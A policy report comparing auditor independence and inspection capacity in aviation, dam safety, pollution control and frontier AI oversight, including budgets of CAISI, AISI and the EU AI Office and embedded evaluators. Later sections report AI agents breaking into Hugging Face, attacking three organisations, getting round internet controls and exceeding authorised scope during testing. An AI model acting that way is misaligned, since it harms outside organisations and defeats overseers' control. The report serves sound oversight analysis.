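In August 2023, FAA managers proposed letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. The official who drafted the request said quality was steadily improving, but the DOT Office of Inspector General analysed his data and found that the number of problems per final inspection had risen by nearly three since December 2020. This doesn't prove that the aircraft got worse, because inspectors may have become stricter, but it doesn't support the official's claim either.

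Before 2019, Boeing could present an aircraft to its own delegated inspectors without notice, sometimes too close to the delivery date for them to inspect it properly. When the FAA took over the inspections, it required Boeing to book them in advance. This rule reduces schedule pressure on inspectors whoever employs them, so the FAA could keep it after returning the inspections to Boeing.

### Certificates in alternate weeks

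After the door plug failed, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, put more inspectors in the factories and set out to hire more than 15 others. The limit gives Boeing a financial reason to fix its quality problems, because the company can't increase deliveries until the FAA is satisfied. Those problems included training. An FAA audit in early 2024 recorded 23 cases in which employees didn't follow a process or lacked the skill for it (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024). The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after what Yamat and Funk (2025) describe as extensive reviews of the production lines.

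The FAA had already begun to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. From 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued them in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) argued that this would free its inspectors to watch more of the production process. That is a good use of their time, because the missing bolts were easier to find before workers covered them.

Alternating weeks also made it possible to compare the inspectors. If aircraft finished in odd and even weeks are similar, any large difference in findings should come from who inspected them. American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s* quotes the FAA as seeing "comparable production quality findings" over eight months. In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the certificates.

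The result is encouraging, but Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own, and managers had good reason not to pressure them during the trial. The pressure may return when the trial is over and deliveries are late. The FAA could repeat the test without warning by sending its own inspectors in a few randomly chosen weeks each year. It could also start counting faults that airlines find after delivery, which would show what both groups had missed.

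The FAA has kept more of the design review for itself. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other critical systems. This is probably better than delegating by default, because a design error affects every aircraft built to that design.

### A certificate for the Brumadinho dam

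Brazil relied on private auditors to judge whether mining dams were safe. On 25 January 2019, a dam collapsed at the mining company Vale's Córrego do Feijão mine near Brumadinho. The dam held tailings, the wet waste left after processing ore. The mud buried Vale's offices and canteen and killed 270 people. The usual count of 272 includes two unborn babies, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026).

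Vale had to send the national mining agency regular declarations that the dam was stable. According to Brazilian press reports at the time, the agency had about 35 inspectors for about 790 such dams. It could not recalculate the stability of each dam, so it depended on the declarations. Vale chose and paid the firm that signed them, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German testing company TÜV SÜD. The subsidiary last certified the dam in September 2018, four months before the collapse.

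Engineers judge a dam's stability partly by its factor of safety, the strength of the material divided by the load on it. A factor of 1 means the dam is about to fail, and a higher one leaves a margin for error. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary had reported drainage problems in March 2018, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It also found that the dam's factor was below the required level, reportedly 1.09 against a target of 1.3. The subsidiary's employees used a different calculation that let the dam pass, instead of refusing to certify it.

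The auditor had therefore found the problem, and its conflict of interest probably explains why it still certified the dam. Prosecutors allege that TÜV SÜD did so to avoid losing Vale as a client, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD & Vale criminal lawsuit*. They also claim that senior people at both companies had known for months that the dam was unsafe. Both companies deny this.

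More inspectors would not necessarily have helped if they had only checked that Vale sent its declarations on time. Like Edenville, the dam failed by liquefaction, which is very hard to foresee by walking along the top. One geotechnical engineer at the agency, with time to ask why the method had changed between two calculations, might have helped more than several extra site visits. That engineer would also have needed to see the calculations, not just the signed declaration.

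The criminal hearings against 11 people from Vale and four from TÜV SÜD opened in Brazil in February 2026 (ECCHR, *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees*, 2026). The court will hear survivors, witnesses and defendants until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury (Agência Brasil, 2026). On 7 April 2026 a higher court reinstated the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, bringing the number of accused to 16. A lower court had dismissed his case in 2024 for lack of evidence (Agência Brasil, 2026). *Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO* reports that more than 160 witnesses are scheduled.

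Munich prosecutors expect to finish their own investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027. About 1,400 claimants are also suing TÜV SÜD in Germany for roughly €600 million, according to *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, the law firm representing them. After three days of hearings in May 2026, the court planned to take further evidence from witnesses and a technical expert. The threat of liability can make auditors more careful, but a manager who signs a certificate today may give less weight to a judgment eight years away.

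### Auditors with a different paymaster

Gujarat, the Indian state where the regulator doubled inspections with little effect on pollution, also required some factories to hire private environmental auditors. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, as Vale did and AI companies often do now. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years.

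The experiment covered 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development projects, the researchers put 233 of them in a new system and left the rest in the old one. In the new system:

- Each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had chosen at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool. It covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a modest profit.
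- An independent technical agency visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, while the true figures were usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. In some cases auditors hadn't taken the measurements at all. Factories could look for the cheapest auditor willing to give them a good report, which left honest auditors with higher costs and fewer clients.

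Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because only they risked heavy penalties if auditors reported honestly.

### Which feature did the work?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The fee was also higher, so an auditor who previously lost money by measuring pollution properly could now afford to do it. Some of the improvement may have come from paying enough for the work, regardless of who paid.

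The bonus came later, and every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Comparing the two years gives only weak evidence of its effect, because by the second year auditors had also learned how the back-checks worked.

Auditors probably reported more truthfully because their incentives changed, not because their skills improved. Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same period and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution.

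Central payment without back-checks would probably have helped less than the whole package. It removes the auditor's reason to please the plant, but an auditor with a guaranteed fee can save money by inventing the figures instead of visiting. A plant could also bribe an auditor who did visit. Back-checks alone would make lying riskier, but plants would still prefer lenient auditors and could stop hiring strict ones. The features therefore probably reinforce each other, but only a larger experiment could measure this effect.

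Such an experiment could switch three features on and off separately, which gives eight combinations. With 473 plants, each group would have only about 59, so researchers would need many more plants to detect small differences. They could start by comparing the new system with and without back-checks, because back-checks need the most public staff.

A permanent scheme could fund the central pool with a levy on the plants. Where only two or three firms are qualified, as with some kinds of dam, random assignment would be little more than a rota, and firms would soon learn whose certificate they were likely to take over. Auditors also need time to learn about an unfamiliar site. The regulator could let a firm stay at a site for a few years, provided that the owner couldn't dismiss it.

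Back-checks let a small regulator monitor many audits, because each firm has several clients. Suppose an agency with 790 dams had enough engineers to recalculate the stability of 40 each year, chosen at random. Each dam would have a 5% chance of selection, but a firm that had signed false certificates for 20 dams would have about a 65% chance that at least one of them was checked. If the penalty were the loss of its right to certify any dam, the firm would be risking all its certification work to please one client. The agency would need engineers good enough to reject a faulty calculation, and would have to pay them enough to stay.

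## What staff, money and time do the bodies that test frontier AI have?

Back-checks need skilled public staff, and few governments employ many people who can test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The work falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, the AI Security Institute in Britain and the AI Office in the European Union. Only the AI Office can force a company to hand over documents or give access to a model, while the other two test what companies agree to show them.

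### CAISSI's $10 million

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until 2026, is a unit of the US Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Other sources put the centre's budget at about $15 million. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, that figure combines up to $10 million that Congress appropriated for fiscal year 2026 with half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which was spread over 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, so the lower figure may now be the better one.

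Under IFP's cost assumptions, $15 million pays for about 33 people and $1 million of computing, and $10 million pays for about 22 people. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each employee, including overheads, because the centre has to compete with AI companies for staff. It adds 10% for other costs, then adds 10% of that total for contractors and 8% for computing. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027.

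CAISI's legal position is a bigger weakness than its budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) credits it with some of the best technical staff in Washington, but points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to them. The centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A House bill would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most the chamber's budget rules allowed.

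The centre has also lost two directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now also its acting director. In October, CNA relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, describes the arrangement as informal. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Others think the centre could gain influence and money, which is plausible because it had little of either.

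It is hard to judge who is right, because in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected within weeks in a letter his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to the letter, an executive order of 2 June also assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. There is good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network would help attackers. But when all results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a finding was suppressed, a test found nothing, or nobody ran the test.

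### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) £240 million in 2025, and AISI's budget is about £66 million a year (about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound), according to an opinion article in Mint, *AI oversight*. That annual budget is nearly nine times CAISI's appropriation. Counting the loan as part of CAISI's budget reduces the ratio to almost six, which is the figure Transformer gives. The two published comparisons therefore differ mainly in whether they count the loan.

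HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, without specifying the period it covers. Spread over three years, the money would raise the annual budget by about 60%, and over five years by about 36%. The same Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking many steps on its own, such as running programs or using websites.

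AISI had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. By October 2026 it had "over a hundred" technical staff, according to a speech by the AI minister. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared the institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. However, Parliament created the factory inspectors to enforce laws, whereas AISI has no direct regulatory powers and needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model.

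Most of AISI's job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, including a technical allowance, according to adverts reposted by Jobs Radar. The top of that range is almost exactly the $195,200 that IFP treats as the going rate for CAISI's technical staff. AISI also contributes 28.97% of base salary to employees' pensions. Leading AI companies can pay technical staff more than a million dollars a year, so AISI has to attract people with something other than money. It can hire from nearly every country, and its founders set it up to avoid much of the usual civil-service procedure.

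Testing with companies' consent has produced more visible results for Britain's AISI than for CAISSI. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, which describe the models and how they were tested, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISSI. Some of CAISSI's work may be classified, so the cards are a poor measure of what it found. They do show that both companies let AISI test their models, although neither had to.

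Public testers can also come to depend on companies for equipment. The British government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will study biological threats and has no role in inspecting the two companies. But a testing body that relied on such credits would depend on the companies it tests, much as the Gulf inspectors did when they flew to rigs on company transport.

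### The EU AI Office and its new powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that it had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission announced 38 new posts (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). If these posts are all filled and come on top of the spring total, the office will have nearly 180 people.

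Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, describes a hiring process that takes several months, during which some candidates accept other jobs. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office faces political pressure, though apparently no formal rule, to balance the 27 nationalities. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, and staff pay little tax on them. At least two people had left the office for AISI that year. Applications for a lead scientific adviser had closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty when the article was written. The office has since filled it.

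Its legal powers are much stronger than those of the other two bodies. Under the EU's AI Act, it can:

- demand technical documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model;
- evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can include source code;
- order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes the office as badly under-resourced for this mandate and notes that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models. He cites the campaign group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the safety unit had in spring.

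On 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, the office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers, with extra questions for those whose models could pose systemic risks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, describes the requests as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The questions covered how the companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. In early November the office was still analysing the answers.

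By then the office also had a more urgent case. In July OpenAI disclosed that, during a test, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office sent both companies further questions on 6 November, although Bloomberg's sources date a request about the incidents to October. The office asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

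The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that Brussels had learned of some from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A reporting duty can't reveal incidents that companies haven't noticed. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others ask the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their own models, such as how much computing they used, because the Act's strictest duties depend on those declarations.

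In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information. Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the office is timid, since the Commission's early cases against social media platforms under another law also produced no fines in their first year. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". A dialogue takes fewer specialists than an evaluation, so the office's capacity will be tested most when it has to examine a model that the developer insists is safe.

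### Dividing by the number of companies

| Body | Money | People | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan | Less than a third of AISI's total | By consent |
| AISI | About £66 million a year, before the new £120 million | More than 100 technical staff | By consent |
| AI Office | €46.5 million initially, by one estimate | More than 140, plus 38 new posts | Compulsory since 2 August 2026 |

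CAISI's whole appropriation is roughly equal to the flat annual fees that a two-reactor plant pays the NRC, before any hourly charges. Even after the 2026 cut, baseline inspections at the country's 55 plants will take very roughly 64,000 hours a year. At the NRC's hourly rate, those inspections cost about $20 million, which is more than CAISI has for all its work.

Assuming that only five companies make frontier models, however, AISI would look about as well staffed per company as the NRC is per plant. AISI would have about $18 million and, with its 2025 staff, 50 people for each company, while the NRC has about 51 people per plant. CAISI would have $2 million to $3 million per company.

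That conclusion would be wrong. One company can release many models in a year, each in several versions, while a reactor stays much the same for decades and its inspectors can learn from earlier visits. Many of AISI's staff also spend their time developing new tests, whereas nuclear inspectors follow procedures that have been used for years. The NRC's total includes people who license new reactors and regulate hospitals' radioactive materials. The ratio also leaves out legal powers. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, but AISI needs a company's invitation however many staff it has.

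With 22 to 33 people, CAISSI can't follow every important model closely, however good its staff are.

### Days before a release

Outside testers usually have to finish before a launch date the company chooses. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

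In 2026, access to models varied between agencies as well as between companies. According to IFP, the US cybersecurity agency still didn't have Mythos weeks after its release, although its job is to protect power grids and other critical infrastructure. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the controlled Anthropic model only days before it went offline. AISI evidently had enough time with the OpenAI and Anthropic models to find vulnerabilities that the companies then listed in their system cards. Readers have little basis for judging what an outside test could have found if the system card omits how many working days the tester had or whether the company had switched off the model's safeguards.

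Why would a few extra days matter? One reason is that dangerous behaviour can be rare. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one of every 1,000 runs. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for faulty valves, except that the supply of runs is unlimited:

P(at least one seen) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

Testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The runs themselves may be quick, but someone also has to examine what the agent did. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how agents are evaluated, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a huge mistake on the way, and only the full record of its steps would reveal the mistake. If a person needs 20 minutes to read each record, 3,000 records take 1,000 hours, or about 14 working days for a team of ten.

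With only five working days, the same team could read about 1,050 records and would have a 65% chance of coming across the behaviour. If the readers recognised it only half the time, the chance of finding it would fall to about 41%. Another AI model could read the records much faster, but the result would depend on how often that model recognises a problem, which the team would also have to test.

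More money can't fully make up for a lack of testing time. A body with a large budget could hire 30 readers for a week, but if it found late that week that its test was badly designed, it would not have time to start again. It also needs staff who are free when the model arrives. Companies choose their own launch dates, so two models may arrive in the same week, and a team busy with one will have to rush the other.

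Outside testers would still miss some of the danger if they had longer before release. The attacks on Hugging Face and the other organisations happened while the companies were testing their own models, so someone who receives a finished model shortly before launch is too late to prevent such an incident. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position than the public bodies. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation, including proposals to embed evaluators inside the companies, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can still limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

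### A test that ran out of hard tasks

Testers with plenty of time can still fail if their tests are too easy. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gives a model software and research tasks to complete by itself and compares its success with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length, measured in that human time, at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts.

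METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. A simple version is:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's horizon and b is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The estimate is reliable if the set includes many tasks shorter than h, which the model usually completes, and many longer than h, which it usually fails.

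Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a new model completes 60% of them. Its horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but how much longer depends on the shape of a curve that nobody has measured in that range. The horizon is 24 hours if b is 1 and 36 hours if b is 0.5. Long tasks are also scarce, so the success rate itself is uncertain. If the 60% came from six successes in ten tasks, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Based on those ten tasks alone, the horizon could be anything from 6 to about 115 hours, even if b is known to be 1.

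In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The result for Mythos was therefore a lower limit, "at least 16 hours". A lower limit is still useful to a regulator that wants to take precautions once a model passes a threshold below 16 hours. It can't show that a model is below a higher threshold, or that this year's model is more dangerous than last year's if both complete nearly all the tasks.

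The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but they take a lot of skilled work. To measure a horizon of about 40 hours, METR or a public body might want 50 tasks of that length, with three people attempting each one to establish how long it takes. Those attempts would take about 6,000 hours, more than three years of work for one person, not counting the time needed to design and check the tasks. If models' horizons doubled every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months.

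This means IFP's estimate that CAISSI needs $84 million a year could be too low. IFP assumes that most tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so the centre can move its engineers to other work once they have built the first set. That may be true of a test for a particular hidden weakness, but METR's experience suggests that for tests of how capable a model is, the engineers would have to start on the next set almost immediately.

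## Which lessons carry over to auditing frontier AI?

Frontier AI developers have more in common with nuclear operators than with the millions of workplaces OSHA covers. There are few of them, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists six companies that signed the White House accord on independent evaluations in September 2026. Developers employ most of the people who understand their models, as oil companies employed most of the experts on deepwater wells. They also set launch dates that are expensive to miss, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Lessons about skilled staff, independence and schedule pressure should therefore carry over fairly well, but methods for choosing which sites to inspect and which equipment to sample need more adapting.

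### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

A company can change an AI model within weeks, far faster than an operator changes a reactor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to examine things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year. Auditors would also review major releases and incidents as they happen and monitor a live model's behaviour automatically. A certificate would lapse when the company changed something the certificate depended on. Without such a rule, an audit that takes three months could certify a model that is no longer in use.

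Risk-based targeting is also harder for frontier AI. Researchers could predict injuries at the workplaces OSHA regulates because they had years of records from thousands of employers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges 80 loss-of-control incidents. Even if all 80 happened as alleged, they come from one company, whose next models may fail in other ways. Auditors will have to work out how a system could fail, as dam engineers do.

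The valve calculation assumed a list of parts, some of them faulty, but an AI model has no such list. It may handle one request well and a slightly different one badly, or cause problems only when hundreds of copies work together. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

Of these lessons, AI companies have been quickest to adopt on-site inspectors. The main reason for having them, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

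In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access its own risk-assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

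Anthropic compares the six-person arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six full-time staff have about 10,800 paid hours a year. If they spend half of those hours on examination, Anthropic is well covered by the standard of nuclear inspection, because 5,400 hours is nearly five times the baseline inspection that a typical two-reactor nuclear plant will now receive.

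But Krell is probably right about volume. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR's August 2026 report counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Working eight hours a day, the three researchers would have had about seven seconds for each item. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Buying more computers also makes an AI company produce evidence faster, which doesn't happen at a reactor.

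### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), and a second assessment will cover the company's monitoring.
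- Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of how models behave.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to interview other people,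 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because an employee studying the same questions could ask a colleague directly, whereas Apollo has to go through OpenAI first if someone who isn't on the approved list approaches it.

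Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It makes sense not to publish unconfirmed remarks, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Letting OpenAI choose the interviewees is harder to defend, because Apollo may never hear what other employees would have said.

Employees may be reluctant to talk to inspectors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, the dismissals could discourage others from speaking, and inspectors who rely on workers to point out hidden faults would learn less.

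### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that would let readers see how much an audit is worth:

| Level | Time | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of the model, and largely the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Internal records, interviews and repeats of some company tests | $1 million or more |
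| 3 | Several years | Authority to examine anything, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they described the first level as the best current practice and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the second level would be feasible by mid-year. METR now has much of the access that level requires in its work at Anthropic. OpenAI's pilots fall between the first two levels, because Apollo will see training records but can't choose freely whom to interview.

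The third level requires someone other than the audited company to pay. No arrangement at Anthropic or OpenAI reliably meets that condition, since the companies choose their evaluators even when they don't pay them.

### Money and access

Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, while the nonprofits it was talking to would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

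A nonprofit evaluator that takes no fee has less reason to please the AI company, but it still needs access to the company's models. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary allegedly certified the dam at Brumadinho to avoid losing a client. An evaluator could likewise soften a finding to avoid losing access, since much of its research and reputation depends on seeing models that outsiders can't. Having someone other than the company pay therefore solves less of the problem for AI evaluators than it did for Gujarat's auditors, unless someone else also chooses the evaluator.

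The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the scheme closest to Gujarat's. A federal clearing house would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. Its weakness is that joining would be voluntary, so a company that expected a strict auditor could stay out unless membership brought it something valuable. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* suggests legal clarity as the reward in its own plan, under which licensed private verifiers would compete for work. Competition for clients rewarded lenient auditors in Gujarat, so someone would need to repeat a sample of the checks made by Fathom's verifiers. Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the US board set up after the Enron accounting scandal.

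State law may make some audits compulsory. Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. California's proposed register of AI auditors could help the state exclude bad ones, but a register alone wouldn't settle who pays for an audit, who chooses the auditor or how long the audit lasts. Under the White House accord, the companies decide all three, and Anthropic and OpenAI have cited the accord in announcing their evaluators.

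| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who sets the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, if the plan for nonprofits applies | Anthropic | Agreement between them |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Agreement between them |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No settled rule | OpenAI | Separate agreements, such as six weeks or four months |
| White House accord | Left to the company | The company | The company and its auditor |
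| Illinois, from 2028 | Probably the company | Probably the company | One audit a year by law, with hours probably left to contract |
| Assurance levels | Someone else, from the third level | The company at first, on standard terms | The level, from weeks to continuous |
| Clearing house | AI companies, through voluntary fees | The clearing house | Accreditation rules could set a minimum |

Under an older arrangement, the inspector had a financial stake in the result. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* reports that the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began as an association of more than 20 entrepreneurs who wanted to inspect and insure steam boilers. An insurer loses money when it passes a faulty boiler, but a modern auditor that only sells certificates doesn't lose money for a wrong pass unless a court makes it pay damages years later.

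### Specialist pay and a steady budget

The audits are cheap by the standards of other hazardous industries. Two second-level audits a year at each of the six companies that signed the accord would cost about $12 million at the lowest estimate, which is less than three American reactors pay in flat annual fees. A levy could easily raise that and would let auditors hire without waiting for the next incident.

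Finding auditors is harder, because they can earn far more at the companies they would audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how California's 2025 AI law leaves companies to manage their own risks and relies on government bodies to verify what they report. Of the people credited on that study, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California emergency office that collects reports of AI incidents. None of these moves is improper, but they show how few qualified people there are. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in AI companies, and propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit.

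Poland planned a single new AI regulator partly so that several agencies wouldn't compete for the same few specialists. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026) reports that the finance ministry's objections to the cost led to a weaker design. Under a February 2026 draft, the regulator's staff and budget would sit inside the digital affairs ministry, whose policies the regulator is supposed to oversee independently. Cutting administrative costs can therefore reduce a regulator's independence, even if it gets all the specialists it asked for.

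### Did launch dates give way in 2026?

AI companies postponed several training runs and releases in 2026. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. News agencies reported the rest.

| Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
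| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models' breaches of three organisations |
| OpenAI, September | Training and other work with tools by its most capable models | An agent that got round internet controls |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
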